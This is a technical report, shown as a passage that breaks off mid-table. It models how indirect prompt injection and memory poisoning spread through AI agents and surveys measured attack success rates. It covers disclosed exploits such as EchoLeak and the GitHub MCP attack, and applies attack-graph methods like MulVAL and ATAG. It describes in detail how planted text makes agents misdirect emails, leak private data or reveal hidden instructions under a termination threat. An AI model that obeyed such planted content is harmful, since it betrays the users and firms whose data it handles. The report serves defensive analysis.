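# Modelling how a compromise in one part of an AI agent spreads to the others

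## What are the parts of an AI agent, and how can a flaw in one reach another?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses tool calls and reads their results until the task is complete. A tool call is a request, written by the model, for ordinary software to do something such as search a folder, open a file or send an email. An agent connects the model to document search, stored notes and tools, so text that an outsider plants in one part can cause another part to take a harmful action. Security researchers and safety engineers already had formal methods for tracing such paths through other systems, and they have begun to apply them to agents.

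*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes an agent as a hybrid of conventional software and AI models. An agent's components are its separable parts. The language model takes in and produces text. Memory holds facts and records of past work. Retrieval tools bring in information, for instance by searching or reading a file, while execution tools change something outside the agent, such as by sending an email or running a command. Some agents also call other agents, or use one model to plan and another to act, and each of these agents and models is also a component.

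### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs the cycle. The program around the model puts the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. The text the model receives at each step is its context.

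He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents, put the same loop into two lines:

Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁)

Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ)

T is the user's task, the A's are the agent's actions so far, and the O's are its observations, or the results of its tool calls. Together they make up Hₜ, the context at step t. The model is π, and ~ means that the program samples the next action, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

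The security problem lies in the second line. The next action depends on the whole of Hₜ, and the formula doesn't limit which parts of the context can affect which parts of the action. A sentence in a web page that the agent read at step two can change the recipient of an email at step nine. Kim and colleagues list this unconstrained flow of data as a separate risk. In traditional software, programming languages, type systems and access controls regulate where a value can go.

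### Why the model does not separate instructions from data

Designers do try to mark the difference. Bolin explains that in Codex, each item in the prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of weight). But the model receives both the roles and the content in one stream of tokens, which are words and word fragments.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website visitor types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never runs the visitor's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because they predict each token from all the previous tokens, whoever wrote them. David C thinks prompt injection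 may never be completely fixed. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when its label shows a different speaker.

There is no firm boundary within the data either. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data that a tool generates, such as an email's sender field, from data that outsiders write, such as the body. In one of its examples, text in the body imitates the punctuation that would begin a second email, and the model mistakes the forged sender for a real one.

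Indirect prompt injection is text planted in material the agent will read, written to change what the agent does. David C applies the term to planted text that the system treats as an instruction, whereas Choi and colleagues also count planted data that the model merely treats as trustworthy. The definition above covers both.

Two more terms come from ordinary software security. A source is a point where untrusted data enters, and a sink is a tool call that can do harm. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies both terms to ChatGPT, where an attacker needs a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party.

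### How memory carries influence from one session to the next

A context is temporary. On Anthropic's agent platform, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever state the agent built up disappears when the session ends. Memory exists to get round this. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describe a cycle in which the agent retrieves from memory, does its work and then writes back. For session number s:

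cₛ = ρ(Mₛ₋₁, xₛ)

Mₛ = U(Mₛ₋₁, τₛ)

Here xₛ is the user's request and Mₛ₋₁ is the contents of memory after the previous session. The retrieval function ρ selects the notes cₛ that seem relevant, and the program adds them to the request before the model runs. When the session ends, the update function U turns τₛ, the record of everything that happened, into stored notes. Depending on the memory system, U may extract facts, rewrite them or merge them with older notes.

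An outsider's sentence can pass through an agent's memory from one session into the next. It enters the record of session one as part of a tool result. U stores some version of it, and ρ returns that version in session two, so the model starts the new task with the sentence already in its context. The source document is no longer there, and the stored version may carry no sign that an outsider wrote it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) demonstrated this kind of delay on models from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Outside content caused assistants to store fabricated memories about the user, which could affect later behaviour once the original text had gone.

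Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into an agent's stored notes, where later sessions read it. Researchers disagree about how much access an attacker needs. Kim and colleagues assume the attacker can manipulate the agent's memory directly, and they regard this as a severe but less practical threat. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker only adds text once, to a single tool result, and the agent's own memory system then saves it. Under that assumption, anyone whose documents the agent reads can attempt the attack.

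Yang and colleagues also distinguish persistence, where the original poisoned entry stays in memory and is retrieved again, from propagation, where later sessions write new entries that repeat it. An agent that acts on a false note and then records what it did may end up with two false notes, and deleting the first would leave the second in place.

### The office assistant

The office assistant is an invented example of an agent. It works for a distributor of goods and has a language model, a document search over a shared folder, a store of long-term notes, a reader for customer files and an email tool. Suppliers upload price lists and delivery terms to the shared folder, so people outside the firm can write to it.

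In the first session, an employee asks the assistant to go through the new supplier documents and note anything worth keeping. One document, which an attacker has uploaded under a supplier's name, gives the attacker's own email address as the new address for the supplier's billing department. The assistant saves this false information as a note.

A week later, in session two, another employee asks the assistant to email the supplier's billing department a summary of the month's invoices. The supplier ships goods directly to the firm's customers, so the assistant reads the customer files to write the summary. It retrieves the note, puts the false address in the recipient field and sends the email.

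| Session | Component | What it does | Attacker's influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Document search | Returns the supplier document | The text contains the false address |
| One | Model | Writes a call to save the address | The call contains the false address |
| Two | Notes | Return the saved address | The note contains the false address |
| Two | Customer-file reader | Returns invoice details | None |
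| Two | Model | Writes a call to send the summary | The false address is the recipient |
| Two | Email tool | Sends the summary | Customer data goes to the attacker |

A component is compromised when an attacker influences its output. A cascade is the spread of a compromise from the component where it entered to others. In the office assistant, the compromise enters at the document search, the source, and spreads through the model and the notes to the sink at the email tool. It never reaches the customer-file reader, but that component's accurate output makes the email harmful. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, lists memory poisoning and cascading failures separately in its top ten for agents. In this example, both are part of a single chain of events, with the poisoned note in the middle.

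Every component worked as intended. The search found a relevant document, the model saved a fact that looked useful, the notes returned it when a task called for it, and the email tool delivered to the address in the call. Testing any one of them alone would probably have found nothing wrong. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* makes a similar point about coding agents, where an attack can enter through ordinary helpful behaviour and the system may keep treating the poisoned memory as legitimate guidance.

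The planted text in the supplier document also contained no command, only a false statement. Yang and colleagues illustrate memory poisoning with an email that tells the agent to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address, which a filter for hidden instructions might catch. OpenAI observes that against well-developed attacks, spotting malicious input becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Nobody can tell from the document alone whether the supplier has changed its billing address, so somebody would have to call the supplier to find out.

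Several researchers have described attacks close to this one. Kim and colleagues list malicious data injection separately from indirect prompt injection, and one of their examples is an attacker who supplies the value of a sensitive financial parameter. In the attacks that Choi and colleagues study, the agent likewise continues the user's task with the attacker's data, but those attacks depend on disguising the data as a tool's output. A paper by He and colleagues distinguishes attacks by the tools they need. Some require an extra tool call that the user's task did not involve. Others only change the arguments of calls the task already needed, and these are generally harder to stop because taking tools away from the agent does not help when the task requires them, as the office assistant's task required sending an email.

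One situation outside the scope of He and colleagues' defence is when the user has authorised a critical argument to be determined entirely by content that an attacker can edit. The office assistant example comes close to this, because the employee left it to the assistant to look up the address but never agreed that a supplier's upload should decide it.

### What a model of the cascade should deliver

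A useful model of how a compromise spreads through the office assistant should let the firm answer four questions, the first three before anything goes wrong.

1. Does a path exist? Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick check: an agent is dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. The office assistant has all three. But the check would flag it just as readily if it had no notes at all, so it cannot reveal the route through two sessions. A model should follow the false address from the shared folder to the recipient field, step by step.

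2. How likely is it? A path that exists may seldom run to its end. The search has to return the document, the model has to save the address, the memory has to bring the note back, and the model has to use it. Yang and colleagues measure storage, retrieval and later action separately, which helps to show where an attack stalls.

3. Which control closes it? The firm could stop outsiders from writing to the folder, have a person approve each note, or restrict email to a checked list of addresses. All three would interrupt this cascade, at different points and at different costs to the people who use the assistant. David C recommends fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. OpenAI's safeguards in ChatGPT include showing users the information about to leave and asking them to confirm, but an employee who was expecting an email to the billing department might well approve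 this one.

4. What happened, after the fact? Anthropic's platform records a version of every change to an agent's memory, along with the session that made it. Such a record would lead an investigator from the false note back to session one, though not by itself to the sentence in the supplier document. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) works through a fuller trace on a different attack, in which an agent deletes its own workspace. The audit starts from the deletion command, finds it in a recalled memory, and follows that memory back to the outside text that produced it.

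Three families of formal methods apply to these questions. Attack graphs link conditions to the attack steps they make possible, so that an analyst can search for routes from a source to a sink. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes a simple version for agents. Information-flow control and taint tracking label data with who may have influenced it and who may read it, and check those labels before a tool call runs. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, models a system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. The analyst then looks for commands that would be hazardous in some context even if every component worked as designed.

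## How often does poisoned text in retrieval or memory end in a harmful tool call?

The false billing address in the office assistant has to pass through five hops: retrieval, adoption by the model, storage, recall and the email call. Researchers have measured each hop. Attackers who plant text achieve their goal in almost none to about three-quarters of trials, depending on the agent.

Single-hop evidence shows how often planted text gets through one hop after reaching it, while end-to-end evidence shows what share of all attempts end in the harmful action. Published figures mix the two, partly because researchers use "attack success rate" for whatever goal they set, whether that is an email sent, a sentence in an answer, or a note saved to memory. Most experiments also skip the first hop by putting the planted text straight into a tool result or a memory file, which assumes that the search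 has already found it.

### From a poisoned note to an action

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested the last steps of an attack by planting text directly in the files that two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, use as memory. They then gave the agents routine tasks. Each figure below comes from ten trials of a single session.

| Agent and model | Writes code that exposes a private key | Installs a vulnerable package | Recommends a chosen credit card |
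|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The first two goals end in tool calls, since the agent has to write a file or run an installer, while the third ends in advice. The attack succeeded against every model for at least one goal. Opus 4.7 never wrote the key-exposing code but installed the package in nine of ten trials, probably because the instruction looked like ordinary project setup. With only ten trials, the true rate behind a result of zero could still be as high as about 28%.

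GPT-5.2's score of zero for the package is misleading, because the model did not recognise the instruction as malicious. In a case that Gadgil and colleagues describe, it copied the instruction into the file that Codex loads at the start of every session and told the user to install the package. This counted as a failed attack under the study's criterion, even though the poisoned text had moved to a more trusted place.

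The team also ran a second test session, with an unrelated session in between. Haiku 4.5 wrote the key-exposing code in six of ten first sessions and in all ten second sessions. By the second session the code was already in a project file, and the model seemed to scrutinize existing content less. Opus 4.7 refused in both sessions but left the planted text in memory in all ten sequences, where a weaker model might later read and follow it.

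These rates apply to an agent whose memory is already poisoned. The study did not cover how the poisoned text gets there, and early attempts to use outside content to make the agents overwrite their own memory files did not easily succeed.

### Why retrieval alone says little

In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured recall and adoption separately. Their main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with a memory system called MemoryOS. The attacker sent the agent one message, which the agent logged. The researchers then asked about 50 questions on each target topic and repeated the process with ten random seeds.

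On average, the memory returned the planted record for 46.5% of questions. When it did, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 76.6% of the time. Both happened for 35.6% of all questions. Using 76.6% as the overall rate would overstate the attack's success by more than a factor of two, because that figure excludes questions for which the record wasn't returned. On a second memory system, MemGPT, the corresponding rates were 37.2%, 48.6% and 18.1%.

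Even the 35.6% figure does not measure the office assistant's path. In that test, the attacker spoke to the agent directly, the memory system routinely logged the message, and the attack ended in text rather than a tool call. Recall also fell as other conversations accumulated, from about 61% on the first question about a topic to about 35% over the first fifty.

The gap between how often planted text is retrieved and how often a model follows it can be much wider. In *SearchInject* (2026), all 104 selected pieces of planted text reached the top five search results, but there was no confirmed case of a model following their instructions. A few cases were unresolved because the requested behaviour was too vague to judge. The models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, were small and often failed at harmless questions too, so their resistance may be partly due to limited ability.

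*Right Facts, Wrong Rule* (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Returning eight search results instead of three raised the retrieval rate from 78% to 97%, but the share of attempts that produced the attacker's wrong answer rose only from 42% to 49%. A firm that tested only whether its search returned the false supplier document would therefore learn little about how many emails are misdirected.

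### From a tool result to a tool call

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tests automatically generated attack texts in AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and messaging environments. The study paired 20 user tasks with 16 attacker goals to make 80 combinations, and ran each attack text six times. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the environment has changed as the attacker wanted, for example because the agent has sent an email or moved money.

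The most effective method succeeded in 45.2% of runs against Qwen3-4B and 4.7% against GPT-5. When four separately generated attack texts were tried per combination, at least one succeeded against GPT-5 in 30% of combinations. The 30% figure is more relevant when an outsider can upload several documents to a shared folder.

Hofer and colleagues also found that a language model was unreliable at judging whether an attack had worked. They had GPT-5-mini score each attempt from the agent's first response, but an agent that says it will send an email may then fail to send it. Only 52% of the successes GPT-5-mini reported for Qwen3-4B, and 29% of those for GPT-5, were confirmed in the environment.

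The risk can also depend on which tool result contains the planted text. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, with 20 trials at each position. The planted text led to the attacker's action in 60% of trials when it was in the first tool result, 20% when it was in the second, and none when it was in the fourth or fifth.

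*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined only which data a model copies from its context into a tool call. A planted memo claimed that the task required four personal details that the benchmark's policy prohibited sending. Across five DeepSeek and Claude models, the model put at least one of these details into the call in 60 of 120 sessions. When the prompt stated some restriction, this still happened in 40 of 90 sessions. The strictest wording reduced it to 8 of 30, and all 8 were sessions with Claude models. The experiment captured the calls before they ran, so it shows attempts to send the data, not completed leaks.

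### Through memory to a later session

Early attacks on agent memory required more access than later ones. AgentPoison (2024) edited an agent's knowledge base directly. MINJA (2025) needed only ordinary queries, but these had to enter a memory that the victim also used. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that MINJA's average success rates were 98.2% for getting its records into memory and 76.8% for the whole attack.

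In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted MINJA so that its text arrived in outside content, as it would in the office assistant. They tested it on 300 tasks, using GPT-5.4 with 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system. The agents stored the attacker's meaning in 58.3% of cases and acted on it in 48.2%. These lower figures may reflect the harder route into memory as much as the newer model.

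Their own attack, built to get through every hop, succeeded more often. The agents stored it in 76.1% of cases, recalled something derived from it in 94.2%, and followed it in 73.4%. Without any poisoning, the agents did what the attacker wanted in 0.35% of cases, so chance explains almost none of this. But Zang and colleagues counted answers and plans as well as tool calls, so the rate for harmful tool calls alone may be lower.

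They also showed that the hops interfere with one another. Across four earlier attacks, rewording the text to make it easier to retrieve cut the rate of successful storage from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory system's own rewriting then cut the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%. The same change in wording can help a text at one hop and hurt it at the next, which is one reason to be careful about multiplying separately measured rates along a path.

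The most detailed measurements come from the MemoryDojo benchmark. Yang and colleagues added an instruction to one tool result in the first session of each sequence, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6-Luna on 93 sequences per memory system. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain attack text and the second is for one that another model revised using feedback from practice agents.

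| Memory system | Stored | Recalled, per later task | Followed, when recalled | Followed at least once in a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 23%, 47% | 46%, 71% |
| Graphiti | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 23%, 30% | 25%, 30% |
| Letta | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 24%, 64% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 14%, 29% | 15%, 40% |
| Memora | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 24%, 32% | 39%, 67% |

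Three of the four attacker goals were tool calls: sending an email, transferring ten dollars and sending a direct message. The fourth was recommending a hotel. Four of the five memory systems stored almost everything, so attacks rarely failed at storage. With plain text, the model usually didn't follow the instruction even when the memory returned it. More attacks failed at recall with Graphiti, apparently because it keeps the full session but returns only short facts extracted from it.

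The last column is higher than a per-task rate because the agent can follow a stored instruction in any later task. With A-MEM and the plain text, the agent followed the instruction in 21% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 46% of sequences. A firm that wants to know whether the assistant will ever send customer data to the wrong address needs the per-sequence rate.

With Graphiti and the revised text, the agent obeyed the instruction in only 4% of runs during the session where it first read it, but in 30% of runs during at least one later session. A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of the runs in which the agent obeyed.

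Yang and colleagues found that a fuller memory reduced the danger but did not remove it. They loaded each system with around 50 harmless conversations before a mixed set of tasks. The agent then followed the planted instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, however, it still followed the instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested both planted commands, as in MemoryDojo, and false facts, as with the office assistant. They ran 3,240 cases on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. On average, OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Of the stored items, 17% affected OpenClaw's behaviour in a later session and 65% affected HERMES's. Multiplying the two rates for each attack type and then averaging gives the share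 of all attempts that affected later behaviour, which is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Both agents ran the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES saves more readily and loads its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw's model has to call a search tool to see its notes. For false facts with no command in them, the closest match to the supplier's address, the combined rate was about 27% on HERMES and about 0.5% on OpenClaw. Neither figure measures how often emails would be misdirected, because the benchmark gave some of the text to the agents directly, as labelled outside data, and counted answers as well as actions.

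### Why rates from older models do not transfer

Attack texts that work on one model often fail on others. Tian and colleagues tuned their text for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Once retrieved, it worked 78% of the time on that version and never on the 3-billion or 14-billion versions. Hofer and colleagues tested texts that had succeeded on Qwen3-4B against other companies' models. The success rate fell below 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although one set of texts reached 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

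Newer models are not always safer. In the single-session tests by Gadgil and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did what the attacker wanted more often on average than GPT-5.2. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the effect of changing models depended on the memory system. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with the newer GPT-5.6-Luna cut the share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed the attacker from 49% to 30% with Memora, but raised it from 5% to 46% with Letta. The attack texts had been tuned on Luna, which explains some of the rise with Letta but not the fall with Memora.

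Changing the whole set-up can change the rate just as much. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) introduced an attack called GhostWriter and reported that agents stored its text in 98% of cases and acted on it in 60%. When Zang and colleagues ran GhostWriter on their GPT-5.4 agents, the agents stored the text in 42% of cases and acted on it in 32%.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and GLM-5.3-Flash, all tested in Yang and colleagues' November 2026 paper. With the revised attack texts, DeepSeek's model followed the injected instructions in 3% to 39% of later tasks and GLM's in 2% to 34%, depending on the memory system. None of the experiments covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so a firm using one of those would have to test its own agent.

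### Two attacks on real products

Researchers have also completed whole attack chains on commercial products. In June 2025, Aim Security's research arm, Aim Labs, disclosed EchoLeak in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*. The attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. First, an outsider sent the employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, its retrieval system returned the email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the information out.

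The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack got past a filter for injected instructions, a filter on links and a restriction on where images could load from. Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known attack on a customer. The sink was the chat window, which loaded an image as chat windows ordinarily do. A model of Copilot that included only the tools the language model could call would therefore have left out this sink.

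In May 2025 Invariant Labs, another security company, published *GitHub MCP Exploited*, which describes an attack on an agent connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers used Claude 4 Opus and a demonstration account with public and private repositories. An outsider posted an issue, a kind of public bug report, on the public repository. When the user asked the agent to look through the open issues, it read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories, including the user's salary, and published it in a proposed change to the public repository.

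Every GitHub tool worked as intended, as did the office assistant's tools. The program running the agent asked for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs pointed out that many users choose to allow all calls and stop checking them.

Both demonstrations show end to end that poisoned text can lead to a harmful tool call, but neither gives a rate, because the disclosures do not say how many attempts failed. Both attacks worked without long-term memory, whereas *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes one that uses it. A user gives an agent an outside source and asks a harmless question about it, and the agent stores a rule hidden in the source. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent recalls the rule and adds the attacker's account as an attendee, which exposes the event to the attacker.

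## How does an attack graph trace a poisoned input to a harmful action?

Security researchers developed attack graphs, which link conditions to attack steps, for computer networks. An intruder in a network may break into a web server, use it to reach a file server, and change a program there that an employee will later run. A scanner that checks each machine separately can list the flaws it finds, but it cannot connect them into a route. The office assistant presents the same difficulty, because checking its shared folder, store of notes and email tool separately would not show how an attack could move from one to another.

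### From whole states to single conditions

Early tools built state graphs, in which each node describes the entire network at one moment: every machine, every known flaw and every privilege the attacker has gained so far. Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, define a state graph as

G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ)

S is the set of states, and τ is the set of transitions between them. Each transition is a single attack step. S₀ contains the starting states, and Sₛ contains the states in which the attacker has succeeded. Any sequence of transitions from a state in S₀ to a state in Sₛ is an attack. A model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, builds the graph automatically.

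State graphs grow very quickly. Longstaff and Wing's small example, with two target machines and four kinds of attack, had 101 reachable states and took about five seconds to build. After they added two machines, four more attacks and several flaws, the graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) ran a tool of this kind on ten machines with five flaws each, and it produced a graph with 10 million edges. Part of the growth is repetition, because if an attacker can take two unrelated steps in either order, the graph contains both orders. The rest comes from the number of combinations, since a system described by 20 yes-or-no facts has just over a million possible states.

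Ou, Boyer and McQueen instead built a graph in which each fact node holds a single statement, such as "the attacker can run programs on the file server". Derivation nodes link each fact to the facts it depends on. Each derivation node stands for one use of a rule, and all the facts it depends on must be true. If several derivation nodes lead to the same fact, any one of them is enough. They describe this kind of graph as showing why an attack can happen, whereas a state graph shows how. The graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines, and they generated graphs for networks of 1,000 machines.

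### How MulVAL derives a path

These graphs come from MulVAL, a program that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005), in *MulVAL*, had presented a year earlier. Its inputs are facts and if-then rules in Datalog, a small logic language. Scanners report each machine's flaws and configuration, and a firewall management tool can supply the list of which machines may connect to each other. One of its 24 rules is:

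```
netAccess(P, H2, Protocol, Port) :-
    execCode(P, H1, Priv),
    hacl(H1, H2, Protocol, Port).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and a name with a capital letter is a variable. If person P can run programs on machine H1, and the network lets H1 connect to H2, then P can connect to H2. Under another rule, an attacker who can connect to a machine with a certain kind of flaw can run programs on it. MulVAL traces an attacker's path from machine to machine by applying the two rules in turn. It keeps applying rules until they yield nothing new, then compares the result with a list of who may read or change which data.

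In one example, MulVAL derived a route from the internet to a confidential project plan. The attacker exploits a flaw in the web server and then one in the file server, which stores the workstations' programs. The last step requires no flaw, because the workstations load their programs from the file server, as the administrators intended, and an employee eventually runs one that the attacker has altered. MulVAL can therefore represent a compromise that spreads through parts that work correctly, which a model of the office assistant must also do.

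The rules also help to show which flaws matter. On a real network, MulVAL's scanner found four flaws on the workstations, but only one gave an outsider a path to protected data. The administrators fixed that one and left the other three, whose fixes would have required restarting the machines.

MulVAL assumes that an attacker never loses a foothold, and that gaining one privilege never makes it harder to gain another. Ou and colleagues call this monotonicity. The program therefore never has to withdraw a fact it has derived, and the order of the attacker's steps doesn't matter. This is why MulVAL could analyse 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds on a desktop computer of the time. The assumption is reasonable for a network, where an intruder who controls a server usually keeps control long enough to use it, but less so for an agent, whose context disappears at the end of each session.

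### The office assistant as facts and rules

The office assistant needs nine facts:

```
canWrite(attacker, sharedFolder).
reads(session1, sharedFolder).
saves(session1, notes).
earlier(session1, session2).
recalls(session2, notes).
reads(session2, customerFiles).
private(customerFiles).
sends(session2, email).
unchecked(email).
```

The last fact means that the email tool accepts any address. Four rules then describe how the attacker's text can move:

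```
R1  inContext(S)  :- canWrite(attacker, Store), reads(S, Store).
R2  inNotes(S)    :- inContext(S), saves(S, notes).
R3  inContext(S2) :- inNotes(S1), earlier(S1, S2), recalls(S2, notes).
R4  leak(S)       :- inContext(S), reads(S, Store), private(Store),
                     sends(S, email), unchecked(email).
```

inContext(S) means that the attacker's text, or something derived from it, is in the model's context during session S. inNotes(S) means that some version of that text was written to the notes during session S. The path to the email has four steps.

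| Rule | Conditions that hold | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The attacker can write to the shared folder, and session one reads it | inContext(session1) |
| R2 | The text is in context in session one, which saves notes | inNotes(session1) |
| R3 | The text is in the notes, and session two comes later and recalls them | inContext(session2) |
| R4 | The text is in context in session two, which reads private files and sends unchecked email | leak(session2) |

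R4 does not apply to session one, which neither reads the customer files nor sends an email. R4's conditions are close to those in Willison's quick check. The other three rules add the path the untrusted content took to session two.

An analyst can test a control by deleting a fact and running the rules again. If outsiders can't write to the folder, none of the four conclusions follows. If the email tool accepts only checked addresses, the leak disappears but the first three conclusions remain, so the false address is still in the notes and another tool might use it later.

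The session labels are needed because of monotonicity. Without them, R1 would permanently establish that the attacker's text is in context, and R4 would combine that fact with the customer files to derive a leak directly. The graph would then contain a path that doesn't exist in the real assistant, because the supplier document leaves the context long before the assistant opens the customer files. The firm would wrongly conclude that switching off the notes would make no difference.

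Even with labels, these rules treat a saved note as permanent, but an employee might correct it or the memory system might merge it with another. A note can also stop being retrieved, as happened to the planted records in tests by Tian and colleagues when other conversations accumulated. An analyst could add a condition to R3 that the note survives until session two, but would have to decide separately whether that was true.

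The rules also rest on cautious assumptions about the model. Under R2, the model may save any text in its context, and under R4, any text in the context can change the recipient of an email. These assumptions follow from the agent loop, which lets any part of the context affect any part of an action. But they also mean that a derived path shows only that the email could go to the attacker. A network rule can rely on the software's documented behaviour, whereas no documentation lists the texts that will persuade a model to save an address.

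### ATAG: attack graphs for groups of agents

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. An analyst describes the application, ATAG combines the resulting facts with a list of known attacks on the application's models, and MulVAL then derives the graph. The paper gives nine kinds of fact and separate sets of rules for misinformation and data leakage. Other tools recover a graph from an agent's source code instead of an analyst's description.

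| Fact | What it records | Role in the published rules |
|---|---|---|
| inputAgent | An agent that receives the user's input | Every attack starts here |
| outputAgent | An agent that gives the final output, as text or an action | The final harm occurs here |
| execCode | A tool that an agent has | None |
| hacl | A direct link between two agents, with its data type and channel | Carries an attack onward, whatever the type or channel |
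| dataFlow | An indirect link through a shared resource | Same as hacl |
| externalInteraction | Contact with an outside service, such as a website or mail server | Some steps require it |
| llmEngine | The model that an agent runs on | Connects an agent to known attacks |
| vulExists | A known attack on a model | Every step requires one |
| missingGuardrail | A safeguard that an agent lacks | Some steps require it |

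The channel is either short-term memory, long-term memory, or one agent's output passed directly to the next as input. In ATAG, the execCode fact lists an agent's tools, whereas the MulVAL fact of the same name means that an attacker can run programs on a machine.

### A database of attacks on models

MulVAL could use public databases of software flaws. No equivalent existed for language models, so Gandhi and colleagues started one. Each record lists an attack, the exact model version it worked on, the technique, the kind of tool involved, the harm and, if the source reported it, the success rate. One record describes an attack on Llama 3 8B through a poisoned document in its search collection, with a success rate of 64%. Another describes a prompt injection that the team used to extract hidden instructions from GPT-4o-mini, and gives no rate. ATAG also uses the success rates to calculate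 risk scores.

At publication, the database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks. At least 30 of those versions therefore had only one record each. Gaps in the database matter because Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. If a firm moved the office assistant to a model that isn't in the database, every step that needs a known attack would fail and the graph would be empty. The firm might take this as evidence of safety even though nobody had tested the model.

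MulVAL, by Ou and colleagues, lets administrators add hypothetical flaws and rerun the analysis to find out whether the network would survive a flaw that nobody has discovered yet. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, checking all possible single flaws took 12 seconds and checking all pairs took 273 seconds. An analyst could use ATAG in the same way by assuming that every model is vulnerable to every listed attack. This is probably a safer starting point than a list of published successes, because attack texts often fail on one version of a model and work on another.

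### The trip planner and the email responder

Gandhi and colleagues applied ATAG to two applications, both running on GPT-4o-mini. One is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. The first picks out the destination and dates from the user's request, the second researches the destination online, and the third writes the itinerary. In the attack, someone adds a sentence to the request telling the planner to prefer a certain travel blog. Hidden text on that blog recommends a location the attacker chose, and the itinerary sends the traveller there.

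The derivation has three steps:

1. The city-selection agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, because it receives the user's input, its model has a known weakness to malicious links, and it lacks input sanitisation (a filter on incoming text).
2. The research agent is vulnerable to "excessive agency", or doing more than its job requires, because it receives data from the city-selection agent, its model has a known weakness to malicious outside content, and it has access to the internet.
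3. The itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation, because it receives data from the research agent, its model has a known weakness to planted search results, and it produces the final output.

In the email responder, which is less linear, an orchestrator passes work to a fetcher, a categorizer, a prioritizer and a drafter, which writes and sends replies. The attacker first sends an email that threatens the agent with termination and tells it to include its hidden instructions in its output. The categorizer complies, and the drafter sends the instructions back to the attacker. In a second email, the attacker asks for recent messages with words like "Confidential" in the subject line, and the drafter replies with their subjects, senders and opening characters.

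| Agent | Vulnerable to | Earlier conclusions required |
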